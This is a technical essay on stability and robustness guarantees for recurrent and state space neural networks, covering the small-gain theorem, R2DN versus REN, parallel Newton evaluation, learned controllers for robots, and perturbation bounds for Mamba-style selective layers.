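Let $G_1$ be the system under control, which engineers call the plant, and $G_2$ the controller. A disturbance $e_1$ acts on the plant's input and measurement noise $e_2$ on the controller's, so the two inputs satisfy

$$u_1 = e_1 - G_2(u_2), \qquad u_2 = e_2 + G_1(u_1).$$

Write $\|u\|_T$ for the energy norm of the first $T$ steps. Suppose that $\|G_j(u)\|_T \le \gamma_j\|u\|_T + \beta_j$ for both systems, all inputs and all $T$, where $\beta_j$ allows for energy stored at the start. The triangle inequality gives

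$$\|u_1\|_T \le \|e_1\|_T + \gamma_2\|u_2\|_T + \beta_2, \qquad \|u_2\|_T \le \|e_2\|_T + \gamma_1\|u_1\|_T + \beta_1,$$

and putting the second inequality into the first gives

$$(1-\gamma_1\gamma_2)\,\|u_1\|_T \le \|e_1\|_T + \gamma_2\big(\|e_2\|_T + \beta_1\big) + \beta_2.$$

If $\gamma_1\gamma_2 < 1$, we can divide by the factor on the left. The resulting bound holds for every $T$, so disturbances of finite energy produce signals of finite energy everywhere in the loop. (The proof uses the first $T$ steps because we don't know beforehand that the full signals have finite energy, and we can't subtract infinity from both sides.)

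Doll and Shames (2026) prove the continuous-time version this way in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. They point out that Lean does not check whether the definitions are the intended ones.

Suppose the plant has gain 4 and the controller's gain is at most 0.2. The product is at most 0.8, so the plant's input is at most $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ times the disturbance $e_1$, and its output is at most 20 times the disturbance. Without the controller, the output would be at most 4 times the disturbance. The theorem therefore guarantees that this controller can't destabilize the plant, but not that it reduces the disturbance's effect on the output.

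The plant $x(t+1) = 0.75\,x(t) + u(t)$, with its state as output, has gain 4. If the controller adds $0.2\,x(t)$ to the input, the loop becomes $x(t+1) = 0.95\,x(t) + e_1(t)$, whose gain is exactly 20. At $0.25\,x(t)$ the state stops decaying, and beyond that it grows exponentially, so the theorem's limit of 0.25 is exact when the controller adds to the input. If the controller subtracts $k\,x(t)$ instead, the loop is stable for every $k$ from 0 up to 1.75, seven times the limit, and at $k = 0.75$ its gain is only 1. The theorem can't prove stability over this wider range because a gain bound contains no information about sign or timing.

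A controller that does nothing satisfies every gain bound. The theorem can therefore only apply to a plant that is already stable without control.

It also leaves open whether the loop equations have a solution. Take a plant that instantly multiplies its input by 4, and a controller that is inactive (returns 0) for measurements below 1 and otherwise returns 0.2 times the measurement. Suppose the disturbance is 0.3. If the controller is inactive, the measurement is 1.2, which is high enough to activate it. If it is active, the measurement is 0.67, which is too low to keep it active, so the equations have no solution. Zakwan and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the loop is well-posed, meaning that it has exactly one solution. Doll and Shames prove the bound for any solutions that exist, without this assumption. In practice, a one-step delay anywhere in the loop solves the problem.

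If both parts have Lipschitz bounds, the same proof can be applied to the difference between two runs to give a Lipschitz bound for the loop. The loop then always has exactly one solution. Sending two different guesses for $u_1$ once around the loop multiplies the distance between them by at most $\gamma_1\gamma_2$, which is less than 1, so repeated passes converge to a single answer.

### A loop inside the model

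In an SSM layer, the activation's output goes on to the next layer. In a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), an earlier design that two of R2DN's three authors developed with Max Revay, it also returns to the state:

$$\begin{aligned} x(t+1) &= A\,x(t) + B_1 w(t) + B_2 u(t) + b_x,\\ v(t) &= C_1 x(t) + D_{11} w(t) + D_{12} u(t) + b_v,\\ y(t) &= C_2 x(t) + D_{21} w(t) + D_{22} u(t) + b_y,\\ w(t) &= \sigma(v(t)). \end{aligned}$$

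The $b$'s are constant offsets. The activations $w(t)$ depend on $v(t)$, which depends on $w(t)$ through $D_{11}$, so the model has to solve an equation at every time step. This implicit layer makes RENs very flexible, since it can reproduce a deep feedforward network with suitable entries in $D_{11}$. It also makes them slow, because a general $D_{11}$ needs an iterative solver, and even a $D_{11}$ with nonzero entries only below the diagonal requires computing the neurons one after another, which is efficient on a CPU but not on a GPU.

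R2DN, the robust recurrent deep network of Barbara and colleagues, keeps the first and third equations and replaces the other two by

$$v(t) = C_1 x(t) + D_{12} u(t) + b_v, \qquad w(t) = \varphi(v(t)),$$

where $\varphi$ is a deep network with Lipschitz bound 1. Nothing needs solving any more, and the depth that a REN would have to encode in $D_{11}$ now sits in $\varphi$. Designers can use any network with a built-in Lipschitz bound of 1, such as a convolutional or residual one.

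The linear part and $\varphi$ form a loop, and the condition on the linear part is the small-gain condition. Its gain from $w$ to $v$ must be below 1. To see that this makes the model contracting, compare two runs with the same input. By the bounded real lemma, there is a stored energy $V(\Delta x) = \Delta x^\top P\,\Delta x$ and a small $\delta > 0$ with

$$V(\Delta x(t+1)) - V(\Delta x(t)) \le |\Delta w(t)|^2 - |\Delta v(t)|^2 - \delta|\Delta x(t)|^2.$$

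Since $\varphi$ never enlarges a difference, $|\Delta w| \le |\Delta v|$. The stored energy of the difference therefore falls by at least a fixed fraction at every step, so the two runs converge to each other exponentially.

For a Lipschitz bound $\gamma$ on the whole model, the linear part must satisfy a stronger inequality that also accounts for the external input and output:

$$V(\Delta x(t+1)) - V(\Delta x(t)) \le |\Delta w(t)|^2 - |\Delta v(t)|^2 + \gamma|\Delta u(t)|^2 - \tfrac1\gamma|\Delta y(t)|^2.$$

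The first two terms on the right again add up to at most zero, and summing the rest over time gives $\|\Delta y\| \le \gamma\|\Delta u\|$.

This condition looks stricter than it is. The recurrence $x(t+1) = 0.9\,x(t) - 1.5\tanh(x(t))$ contracts, because its slope always lies between −0.6 and 0.9. With $\varphi = \tanh$, however, the linear part has gain $1.5/(1-0.9) = 15$, far above the limit. The same recurrence can be written as

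$$x(t+1) = 0.15\,x(t) - 0.75\,\varphi(x(t)), \qquad \varphi(v) = 2\tanh(v) - v.$$

This $\varphi$ has slopes between −1 and 1, and the linear part now has gain $0.75/0.85 \approx 0.88$. Training can find this second form because it adjusts both parts together. Barbara and colleagues similarly note that the learned weights can absorb a rescaling of the signals between the two parts.

### Constructing the weights

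For a contracting R2DN with $n$ states, training adjusts four matrices without constraints: $X$ (of size $2n\times 2n$), $Y$ ($n\times n$), $\mathcal B_1$ and $C_1$. The model splits $X$ into a left half $X_1$ and a right half $X_2$, each with $n$ columns, and builds three $n\times n$ blocks:

$$H_{11} = X_1^\top X_1 + C_1^\top C_1 + \epsilon I, \qquad H_{21} = X_2^\top X_1, \qquad H_{22} = X_2^\top X_2 + \mathcal B_1\mathcal B_1^\top + \epsilon I.$$

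With $H_{21}^\top$ in the upper right corner, they form a positive definite matrix $H$. The model then computes

$$E = \tfrac12\big(H_{11} + H_{22} + Y - Y^\top\big), \qquad A = E^{-1}H_{21}, \qquad B_1 = E^{-1}\mathcal B_1.$$

$E$ is always invertible because its symmetric part is positive definite. The gain bound follows from the stored energy defined by the matrix $P = E^\top H_{22}^{-1}E$. The remaining matrices and offsets don't affect contraction and can take any values.

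With one state and one channel, we can check the gain directly. Let $X^\top X$ have diagonal entries $p$ and $s$ and off-diagonal entry $r$, and write $b$ and $c$ for $\mathcal B_1$ and $C_1$. Then

$$A = \frac{2r}{p+s+b^2+c^2+2\epsilon}, \qquad \text{gain} = \frac{|B_1c|}{1-|A|} = \frac{2|bc|}{p+s-2|r|+b^2+c^2+2\epsilon}.$$

Because $X^\top X$ is positive semidefinite, $p+s \ge 2|r|$. And $b^2+c^2 \ge 2|bc|$, so the gain is below 1 whatever numbers training produces.

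The version with a prescribed Lipschitz bound adds terms to $H$ and requires $D_{12}$ and $D_{21}$ to have norms below $\sqrt\gamma$, which the Cayley transform can ensure. Barbara and colleagues give a construction only for $D_{22} = 0$, which removes the direct linear path from input to output. The input can still reach the output within the same step through $\varphi$, but they warn that the restriction may reduce accuracy when $\gamma$ is small.

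### How R2DN compares with RENs

Barbara and colleagues trained RENs and R2DNs with similar numbers of parameters on an NVIDIA RTX 5090. The tasks were to model the vibrations of an F-16 aircraft, estimate the state of a reaction-diffusion process from measurements, control a linear system, and classify images read one pixel at a time. The times below are for one step in the first three rows and for a whole image in the last two.

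| Task | REN | R2DN | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft vibration | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22.4× |
| State estimation | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30.0× |
| Feedback control | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | 45.7× |
| Permuted MNIST (784 pixels) | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27.3× |
| CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels) | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 14.5× |

The RENs' $D_{11}$ had nonzero entries only below the diagonal, so in the image tasks each step computed up to 152 neurons one after another, while R2DN needed only a few matrix multiplications. The difference in speed depends on the hardware and would probably be smaller on an ordinary processor.

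Accuracy was similar on most tasks. R2DN did slightly worse on the aircraft data and CIFAR-10, and better at state estimation. In a separate test, both designs learned a single nonlinear function with networks of increasing size. As accuracy improved, computing time rose much faster for RENs than for R2DNs, so R2DN's speed advantage should grow for larger models.

All of these models were contracting, but none had a prescribed Lipschitz bound. The experiments therefore give no evidence on how much accuracy such a bound costs, and the image classifiers have no certified radius by design. One could still compute a bound after training. Let $g<1$ be the gain from $w$ to $v$ and let $g_{vu}$, $g_{yw}$ and $g_{yu}$ be the gains of the linear part's other paths, with the output as the first index. The incremental small-gain argument then gives

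$$L \le g_{yu} + \frac{g_{yw}\,g_{vu}}{1-g}.$$

But nothing in the training keeps this number small, and it grows without limit as $g$ approaches 1.

### Evaluating a nonlinear recurrence in parallel

R2DN's loop also makes it hard to parallelize over the sequence. The parallel scan works for a linear recurrence because two consecutive steps combine into one step of the same form. Two steps of $x \mapsto \tanh(2x+u)$ give $\tanh(2\tanh(2x+u_1)+u_2)$, which is not a single step with different coefficients, and the formula gets longer with every merge. A REN or R2DN therefore normally processes a sequence one step at a time. Designers accept this partly because nonlinear recurrences can solve some state-tracking tasks that linear ones can't.

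There is a way round the problem, which is to guess all the states at once and improve the guess. Write the recurrence as $s(t) = f_t(s(t-1))$, where $f_t$ includes the input at step $t$. Given a guess $s^{\text{old}}$ for the entire sequence, Newton's method replaces each $f_t$ by its tangent at the guess and solves

$$s^{\text{new}}(t) = f_t\big(s^{\text{old}}(t-1)\big) + J_t\,\big(s^{\text{new}}(t-1) - s^{\text{old}}(t-1)\big),$$

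where $J_t$ is the Jacobian of $f_t$ at $s^{\text{old}}(t-1)$. This recurrence is linear in the new states, so a parallel scan solves it in about $\log T$ stages. Each iteration makes at least one more state exact, starting from the beginning, so $T$ iterations always suffice. That many would be slower than ordinary evaluation, so the method is useful only if it converges in a few.

According to *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025), whether a nonlinear state space model can be computed efficiently in parallel depends on how its recurrence treats small errors. The paper measures this with the largest Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, the long-run average exponential rate at which a small difference between two states grows. If $\lambda$ is negative, small differences die out. If it is positive, the system is chaotic,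 and a tiny early error can grow until the later states are completely wrong, even though the sequence satisfies every equation almost perfectly.

Their main theorem puts numbers on this. Let $\sigma_{\min}$ be the smallest factor by which the equations translate an error in the states into a visible mismatch. Up to constants that allow for temporary growth or decay,

$$\sigma_{\min} \ge 1-e^{\lambda}\ \text{ if } \lambda<0, \qquad \sigma_{\min} \le e^{-\lambda(T-1)}\ \text{ if } \lambda>0.$$

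For $\lambda = -0.1$, the factor is at least about 0.095 for sequences of any length. For $\lambda = 0.1$, it is at most about $4\times10^{-44}$ over 1,000 steps, which is far too small for a computer to detect the error.

In tests on random recurrent networks, the number of Newton iterations rose sharply as $\lambda$ crossed zero. On an H100 GPU, Newton's method was about ten times faster than step-by-step evaluation for predictable networks and about ten times slower for chaotic ones. Gonzalez and colleagues also simulated nine chaotic systems for 30,000 steps, along with observers, which are stable systems that reconstruct another system's state from partial measurements. Newton's method needed 697 to 30,000 iterations for the chaotic systems, but only 2 to 14 for the observers.

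A contraction certificate guarantees that $\lambda$ is negative. If differences between states shrink like $K\alpha^t$, then $\lambda \le \log\alpha < 0$ for every input and at every point in training. The certificate therefore helps with speed as well as safety, although a negative $\lambda$ alone does not determine the number of iterations. Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the total time is proportional to $(\log T)^2$ if the errors don't first grow by a factor that increases with $T$, a condition that strong contraction ensures. If every step shrinks differences to at most a fraction $\beta$ of their size, comparing the Newton recurrence with the true one shows that each iteration multiplies the largest error by at most $2\beta/(1-\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.2$, the error at least halves each time, so 20 iterations reduce it a millionfold. For $\beta$ above 1/3, this argument no longer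 guarantees that the error shrinks, and a model with long memory has $\beta$ close to 1. Such models have to rely on the method converging faster in practice than in the worst case.

In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) adapted two classic nonlinear recurrent networks, the GRU and the LSTM, and trained versions with 7 billion parameters. Three Newton iterations were enough to evaluate the networks in parallel in all cases. The models predicted text about as well as transformers and Mamba2 models of similar size. Parallel evaluation was up to 665 times faster than a naive step-by-step implementation, which is a weak baseline. Computing the gradients takes only one scan because the gradient recurrence is already linear.

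Danieli and colleagues caution that anyone who designs a new recurrence must check convergence again. Dense Jacobians would make merging steps as slow as it is with a dense $A$ in a linear core, so they redesigned both networks to give the Jacobians a simpler structure, much as Mamba uses a diagonal state matrix. Gonzalez and colleagues note that the ParaRNN models also clip the norms of their weight matrices, and attribute the fast convergence to the resulting contraction.

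R2DN is contracting, but its Jacobian, $A + B_1\varphi'C_1$, is dense. The MNIST model has 96 states, 784 steps and batches of 512 images, so storing the Jacobians for one batch would take 3.7 billion numbers, or about 15 gigabytes in single precision. Barbara and colleagues suggest building the linear part from many small systems in parallel, but $\varphi$ would still mix them. Methods that approximate the Jacobian need less memory but more iterations.

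*Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) interprets each Newton iteration as a linear state-space layer, which makes a contracting nonlinear layer equivalent to a stack of about $\log T$ linear ones. But the coefficients of those linear layers depend on the previous iteration's states, so the exact gain formula for a linear core does not apply to them. The certificate applies to the nonlinear model and, strictly, only to the exact solution of its recurrence.

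If the model is contracting, a program that stops early can bound the error this causes in its states. Let $r(t) = s(t) - f_t(s(t-1))$ be the mismatch at step $t$. Each mismatch perturbs the state, but contraction shrinks the effect over later steps, so the error in any state is at most $K\max_t|r(t)|/(1-\alpha)$. The program can compute the mismatches exactly, apart from rounding, and subtract the resulting error bound from the classifier's margin.

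### A certified controller around a plant

When the loop runs through the outside world, the designer controls only one half of it. Zakwan and colleagues use an L2RU with their diagonal core as that half. They assume that the plant is causal, that its L2 gain has a known finite bound $\hat\gamma$, and that the loop is well-posed. Then they set the controller's bound to

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\hat\gamma + \varepsilon}$$

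for a small positive $\varepsilon$, so that $\gamma\hat\gamma < 1$. Training can now minimize any cost by ordinary gradient descent, and every controller it passes through on the way keeps the loop stable. Only the controller's L2 gain matters for this kind of stability, so it doesn't need a Lipschitz bound.

Zakwan and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated group of wheeled robots that had to reach their goals without hitting obstacles or each other. Each robot's state is its position and heading, and its inputs are speed and turning rate. One controller reads all the states and commands all the robots. It had three layers with 11 states each. The cost combined distance from the goal, control effort and penalties for coming too close to an obstacle or another robot, averaged over sampled starting positions. They calculated a gain of 18.573 for a single robot, which is also the gain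 of the group because the robots don't influence one another physically. This limits the controller's gain to about 0.054. (They report setting it to $1/(18.57+0.001)$, which makes the product 1.0001, presumably through rounding.)

In the published simulation, four robots reach their goals without colliding. The theorem does not guarantee that the robots avoid collisions; they do so only because training penalized collisions. Zakwan and colleagues conclude that the gain limit does not appreciably reduce expressivity, but they did not train an unrestricted controller for comparison.

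There is a more serious problem with the plant. Its printed equation is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \tau B(\theta_k)\,u_k,$$

where $\tau$ is the time step and $B(\theta_k)$ converts speed and turning rate into motion. If a robot drives one metre away from the origin and stops, its input has finite energy, but its position stays at one metre for ever and so has infinite energy. With position as the output, this plant has no finite L2 gain, and 18.573 cannot be a bound for it. The guarantee then fails too. A controller that sets the robot's speed to 0.01 times its distance from the origin has a gain far below 0.054, yet it sends a robot that faces outwards away exponentially fast.

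The approach would work if each robot already had a simple inner controller that steers it back to its goal. For a robot on a line, an inner controller that moves it back at $k$ times its distance from the goal gives a finite gain of $1/k$, provided the time step is short. The learned controller could then improve the route without endangering stability. The published equations do not include such an inner controller, so the simulation shows that the trained controller performs well in the cases tried but does not certify the loop.

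### When the plant's gain is only an estimate

The bounded real lemma can be used to compute the gain of a stable linear plant to any desired accuracy, but if the plant is nonlinear, an engineer may have only recorded data from which to estimate it. The theorem needs an upper bound on the gain. Zakwan and colleagues acknowledge that a finite set of simulations usually gives a lower bound, because the worst input may not be among those tried.

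Relying on a measured gain that is lower than the true gain can make the loop unstable. Take the plant $x(t+1) = 0.75\,x(t)+u(t)$ again, whose true gain is 4. White noise as input gives an output only about 1.5 times as large. An input held constant for 20 steps gives a ratio of about 3.4 over those steps. An engineer who trusts the 3.4 figure could allow a controller gain of 0.29, since $3.4\times0.29 = 0.99$ is below 1. But a controller that adds $0.29\,x(t)$ to the input turns the loop into $x(t+1) = 1.04\,x(t)+e_1(t)$, which is unstable.

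If the plant's gain is only estimated, the proof depends on the true gain being low enough. The controller's bound still holds, so a controller with bound 0.2 is safe with any plant whose gain is below 5. If the estimate is 3.4, the true gain can be up to 47% higher and still meet this condition. More trials can make it plausible that the true gain is below 5, but they cannot prove it. Fitting an SSM to the recordings and computing a bound for the fitted model does not prove it by itself either, because the real plant may differ from the model.

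Performance boosting, another approach that Zakwan and colleagues mention, applies to a plant that is already stable and needs a bound only on the difference between the plant and a model of it. In a common form, the controller runs the model alongside the plant and reacts only to the gap between measurement and prediction. If the model is perfect, the gap contains only outside disturbances. The controller's actions don't affect it, so there is no feedback loop to destabilize, and any controller with finite gain is safe. If the model is imperfect, a loop remains, and its gain is the controller's gain times the gain of the modelling error. For a plant of gain 4 and a modelling error of gain 0.4, the bound on the controller's gain can be anything below 2.5, ten times what the plain small-gain condition allows. The engineer still has to prove an upper bound on the modelling error, and recordings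 alone are not enough for that.

This arrangement also affects training time. Zakwan and colleagues expect the parallel scan to save much time when the plant is linear or is itself an SSM. But a scan needs the whole input sequence in advance, and in an ordinary loop the controller's next input depends on its last output. If the controller is nonlinear, the whole loop is a nonlinear recurrence even when the plant is linear, so it must be simulated step by step or solved with Newton's method. With a perfect model, the controller's inputs are instead the disturbances, which a simulation can draw beforehand, so the controller and plant can be scanned one after the other. Massai and colleagues note that simulating a nonlinear plant often takes up most of the training time anyway, in which case the slower but more accurate square core may be the better choice.

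## Do the guarantees survive input-dependent recurrences such as Mamba?

Every certificate for a linear core relies on the core's matrices being the same for all inputs. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, instead computes the coefficients of its recurrence from the current input, so it can store some tokens and skip others. *Generalization Error Analysis for Selective State-Space Models Through the Lens of Attention* points out that stability is easy to impose on a time-invariant model, whereas a selective model such as Mamba is inherently nonlinear.

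Mamba's state matrix is diagonal, so a layer's state splits into many separate numbers. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, call each of them, together with its update, a cell. A cell follows

$$x(t) = a(t)\,x(t-1) + b(t)\,u(t), \qquad a(t) = e^{-\lambda\tau(t)}.$$

The decay rate $\lambda > 0$ is a weight, fixed after training. The layer computes the positive timescale $\tau(t)$ from its input, and $b(t)$ also depends on the input. (The Mamba literature writes $\Delta$ for the timescale, but here $\Delta$ stands for a difference between two runs.) When the timescale is large, $a(t)$ is close to 0, and the new input mostly replaces the old state. When it is tiny, the state barely changes. The output is a sum of the states with input-dependent coefficients.

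A Mamba layer doesn't have a finite L2 gain if its input can be arbitrarily large. It multiplies the input by two coefficients that are proportional to the input, so for large inputs the output grows roughly as the cube of the input. In practice, a normalization layer before every Mamba block keeps the values within a fixed range.

### The extra term

Take two runs with different inputs and mark everything in the second run with a tilde. Subtracting one update from the other gives

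$$x(t)-\tilde x(t) = a(t)\big(x(t-1)-\tilde x(t-1)\big) + \big(b(t)u(t)-\tilde b(t)\tilde u(t)\big) + \big(a(t)-\tilde a(t)\big)\,\tilde x(t-1).$$

In a linear core the last term is zero, because both runs have the same coefficients, but here it is proportional to the state. Suppose both runs start with a state of 1 and nothing is added to it, but the coefficient is 0.99 in one run and 0.98 in the other. After 100 steps the states are 0.37 and 0.13. Both runs are stable, and the whole gap of 0.23 comes from the coefficients. If the state had started at 1,000, the gap would be 233.

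Changing coefficients can also make a recurrence unstable. The two matrices in the earlier discussion of projection are both stable. Each has 0.5 on the diagonal and a single 2, above the diagonal in one and below it in the other. But a recurrence that alternates between them multiplies its state by about 4.5 every two steps. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness*, point out this danger and prove that Mamba avoids it, so bounded inputs always give bounded outputs. They treat each step as running the same stable differential equation for a time $\tau(t)$, with the input determining only the duration. This is easy to see for a diagonal state matrix, because every $a(t)$ lies between 0 and 1 and multiplying a number by such factors cannot make it grow.

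A bounded state can still be very sensitive to the input. Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, claim to rule this out by proving that Mamba's largest Lyapunov exponent is never positive. They define the exponent through the derivative of each state with respect to the previous state. In a cell that derivative is $a(t)$, which is below 1, so the result follows. But the derivative with respect to the input contains the term $\frac{\partial a}{\partial u}\,x(t-1)$, which does not appear in the exponent. Their theorem also considers a change at only one step, whereas rounding errors or an attacker can alter every step. Finally, the exponent limits how fast a change grows but not how large its effect is. For example, the linear system with eigenvalue 0.999 has a negative exponent and a gain of 1,000.

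The experiments show that ordinary rounding does little harm. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, switching from 32-bit numbers to the two common 16-bit formats changed the accuracy of Mamba models by 0.10 and 0.48 percentage points on average. For Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text, the changes were 0.13 and 0.41. These figures are weak evidence about the worst case, because rounding errors are not chosen to do damage.

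### A gain bound for every scheduling signal

Control engineers have long worked with linear parameter-varying systems, whose matrices depend on a scheduling signal, such as an aircraft's speed, that they measure while the system runs. A selective layer fits this description if we treat the quantities that determine its coefficients as the scheduling signal.

*Unconstrained Parametrizations of Discrete-Time Linear Input–Output Models* (Kon, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) gives a free parametrization of models that compute each output from a fixed number of past inputs and outputs. The coefficients depend on a scheduling signal and may come from a neural network. The L2 gain stays below a chosen $\gamma$ for any weights, input and scheduling signal. The proof uses the same quadratic storage function for all values of the scheduling signal, so the storage inequality holds at every step, even when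 the coefficients change, and can be summed over steps as for a linear core. The parametrization covers every model that can be certified with a single storage function of this kind, but excludes models that need one that varies with the scheduling signal.

The bound holds for every scheduling signal, including one computed from the input, but it bounds only the gain. For example, the model $y(t) = p(t)\,u(t)$ has gain at most 1 whenever the scheduling signal $p$ stays between −1 and 1. Setting $p = \sin(u)$ gives the earlier example $y = u\sin(u)$, in which a tiny change to a large input can change the output by any amount. The difference between two runs obeys the linear equations only if both runs have the same scheduling signal. Otherwise the extra term appears again, and the storage inequality does not cover it.

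A gain bound is enough for the small-gain theorem, so a model of this type could safely control a stable plant of known gain even if the model's coefficients depend on the measurements.

### Each step as a weighted average

To bound the sensitivity of a Mamba cell, Humphries and Midgley use a relation between its two coefficients. If the input stays constant while the differential equation runs for time $\tau(t)$, then $b(t) = (1-a(t))\,B(t)/\lambda$, where $B(t)$ is the input coefficient before the conversion to discrete steps. With $c(t) = B(t)u(t)/\lambda$, the update becomes

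$$x(t) = a(t)\,x(t-1) + \big(1-a(t)\big)\,c(t).$$

The new state is a weighted average of the old state and $c(t)$, the equilibrium where the state would settle if the current input and coefficients stayed fixed. The weight on $c(t)$ is $1-a(t)$, called the input weight. If $c(t)$ always lies between $-M$ and $M$ and the state starts in that range, the state stays there, however slowly the cell forgets. A program that bounds $a(t)$ and $b(t)$ separately overestimates the state's range because it combines the slowest forgetting with the largest input term, which cannot occur together. On one trained model, this made the bound about 95 times too large.

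In these terms, the difference between two runs is

$$x-\tilde x = a\,(x_{\text{old}}-\tilde x_{\text{old}}) + (1-a)(c-\tilde c) + (a-\tilde a)(\tilde x_{\text{old}}-\tilde c).$$

The first two terms again form a weighted average. The third would fit in if $a-\tilde a$ also shrank in proportion to the input weight. Humphries and Midgley prove that it does, provided that the two timescales differ by at most a factor $e^\rho$ at every step:

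$$|a-\tilde a| \le (e^\rho-1)(1-a).$$

The input weight $1-e^{-\lambda\tau}$ is zero at $\tau=0$ and flattens as the timescale $\tau$ grows, so lengthening or shortening $\tau$ by 1% changes the weight by at most 1%.

Let $\eta$ be the largest difference between the two equilibria at any step. The old state and the equilibrium both lie between $-M$ and $M$, so they are at most $2M$ apart, and

$$|x-\tilde x| \le a\,|x_{\text{old}}-\tilde x_{\text{old}}| + (1-a)\,E, \qquad E = \eta + 2M(e^\rho-1).$$

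The new gap is at most a weighted average of the old gap and $E$, so two runs that start from the same state never get further apart than $E$, however long the sequence is.

For $M = 1$, $\eta = 0$ and $\rho = 0.01$, the theorem's bound is 0.0201. In one example, the equilibrium alternates between 1 and −1 with very short timescales. One run has 1% longer timescales whenever the equilibrium is 1, and the other has 1% longer timescales whenever it is −1. The first state settles near 0.005 and the second near −0.005, so the gap is 0.0100. In general, this construction gives gaps arbitrarily close to $\eta + 2M\tanh(\rho/2)$. Humphries and Midgley searched numerically for larger gaps and found none, so for small changes the bound is probably about twice the true worst case. Once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.69, the bound is no longer useful, because the states' limited range already gives a better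 one.

Mamba computes the timescale as $\tau = \log(1+e^z)$, where $z$ is a number computed from the input. A change in $z$ changes $\log\tau$ by at most the same amount, even when $\tau$ is almost zero. A bound on the change in $z$ is therefore also a valid $\rho$.

The released Mamba code uses the simpler input term $\tau(t)B(t)u(t)$. The update is still a weighted average, but its equilibrium is larger by the factor $\lambda\tau/(1-e^{-\lambda\tau})$. That factor grows with the timescale, so the timescale needs an upper limit. The constant 2 in the bound also becomes 3. If $\lambda\tau$ never exceeds 1, the factor is at most 1.58, and the bound in the example rises from 0.0201 to about 0.048.

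### Bounds that grow with length

Cao and colleagues earlier proved a robustness bound that grows linearly with sequence length. Humphries and Midgley attribute this growth to measuring the change in timescale as a difference, $|\tau-\tilde\tau|$; they use a ratio instead. A fixed difference can change $a$ by far more than the input weight. If $\lambda\tau$ is 0.0001 and changes by 0.01, $a$ changes by about 100 times the input weight. Such errors add up from step to step unless the timescale always stays above some positive floor, in which case the bound levels off at a height proportional to one over the floor.

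If we know only the difference between the timescales, the growth is partly real. Let $\lambda = 1$, let both states start at 1, and let the equilibrium be −1 throughout. Let the timescale be 0.001 in one run and 0.000001 in the other. After 1,000 steps, the first state has moved 63% of the way to −1 while the second has barely moved, so a difference of about 0.001 in timescale produces a gap of about 1.26. To cause this in Mamba, $z$ would have to change by 6.9, which is not a small perturbation. Comparing the timescales by their ratio excludes such cases, which is why Humphries and Midgley's bound doesn't grow.

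They compared the two approaches on a single cell with $\rho = 0.01$. When the timescale stayed between 0.001 and 0.1, the bound based on differences exceeded theirs from about step 40. It then levelled off at about 26 times their bound if the calculation used the floor of 0.001, and otherwise kept growing. With Mamba's timescale formula, whose floor in this test was about $10^{-21}$, the bound based on differences was larger from step 2 and more than 2,600 times larger after 3,000 steps.

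A floor also appears in *Distributed Learning with Selective State Space Models* (Piaseczny, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which bounds the gradients of the training loss with respect to the weights of a single selective layer, independently of sequence length. The bound contains the square of $1/(1-e^{-\lambda\delta})$, where $\delta$ is the floor and $\lambda$ the slowest decay rate. With $\lambda = 1$, this square is about a million for a floor of 0.001 and about $10^{42}$ for a floor of $10^{-21}$, so the bound can be too large to be useful even though it doesn't depend on sequence length.

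### A test on trained blocks

Humphries and Midgley extended their theorem from one cell to a whole Mamba block and tested it on two small models. Each had two blocks and predicted price movements from the order book of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. One model kept its timescale between 0.001 and 0.1, and the other used Mamba's formula for the timescale. The slope in the table is the largest possible change in any output of the block, divided by the largest change in any component of its normalized input at any step, in the limit of small changes.

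| Timescale | Block | Certified slope | Slope with the difference-based bound, 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited range | 1 | 9.3 million | 5.0 billion |
| Limited range | 2 | 6.1 million | 3.3 billion |
| Mamba's formula | 1 | 18.5 million | 359 billion |
| Mamba's formula | 2 | 14.6 million | 287 billion |

The new bound is much tighter than the old one on long sequences, but it is still very large. Gradient attacks, which search for the most damaging small change, found slopes of about 2 to 60, which are 300,000 to 3 million times smaller than the bound. If a block's outputs were class scores with a margin of 2.8, a slope bound of 10 million would certify only changes of up to $1.4\times10^{-7}$ per component.

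The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but rounding matters at that scale. For changes of $10^{-6}$, the possible rounding errors in a 32-bit recurrence exceeded the certified change of the state in about half of the limited-range model's cells. In a 16-bit format, some of that model's coefficients $a(t)$ rounded to exactly 1, so the update was no longer a weighted average.

The attacks support the claim that sensitivity need not grow in proportion to length. As length increased from 10 to 5,000 steps, the slopes found in the attacks grew 1.4- to 7.3-fold, while the difference-based bound without a floor grew at least 445-fold.

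A certificate for one prediction only has to hold near one input, so its bound can be much tighter than one that covers all inputs. Humphries and Midgley also computed a bound around each of their test inputs, using the actual timescales and states instead of the worst possible ones. For changes of up to 0.0001, this local bound was at most 12.7 times the slope that the attacks found. Comparing timescales by ratio instead of by difference makes almost no difference on a known input, so the log scale helps only with guarantees for all inputs. However, a local bound has to be recomputed for every new input, while L2RU's bound is known before any input arrives.

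### Where the slack comes from

To locate the slack in the bound for all inputs, Humphries and Midgley compared the certified change after each stage of a block with the largest change that random perturbations caused there. These are the ratios for the first block of the model with the limited timescale:

| Stage | Certified change divided by largest observed change |
|---|---|
| Input to the recurrence | 8.2 |
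| Input coefficient $B$ | 134 |
| Equilibrium $c$ | 537 |
| State | 15,400 |
| Readout from the state | 324,000 |
| Block output, after the gate and output projection | 46.5 million |

The recurrence, where the theorem applies, multiplies the ratio by about 29, while the gate and output projection together multiply it by more than 140. These ratios overstate the slack because random perturbations rarely reach the worst case, but they suggest that a better theorem about the recurrence would remove only a small part of the slack.

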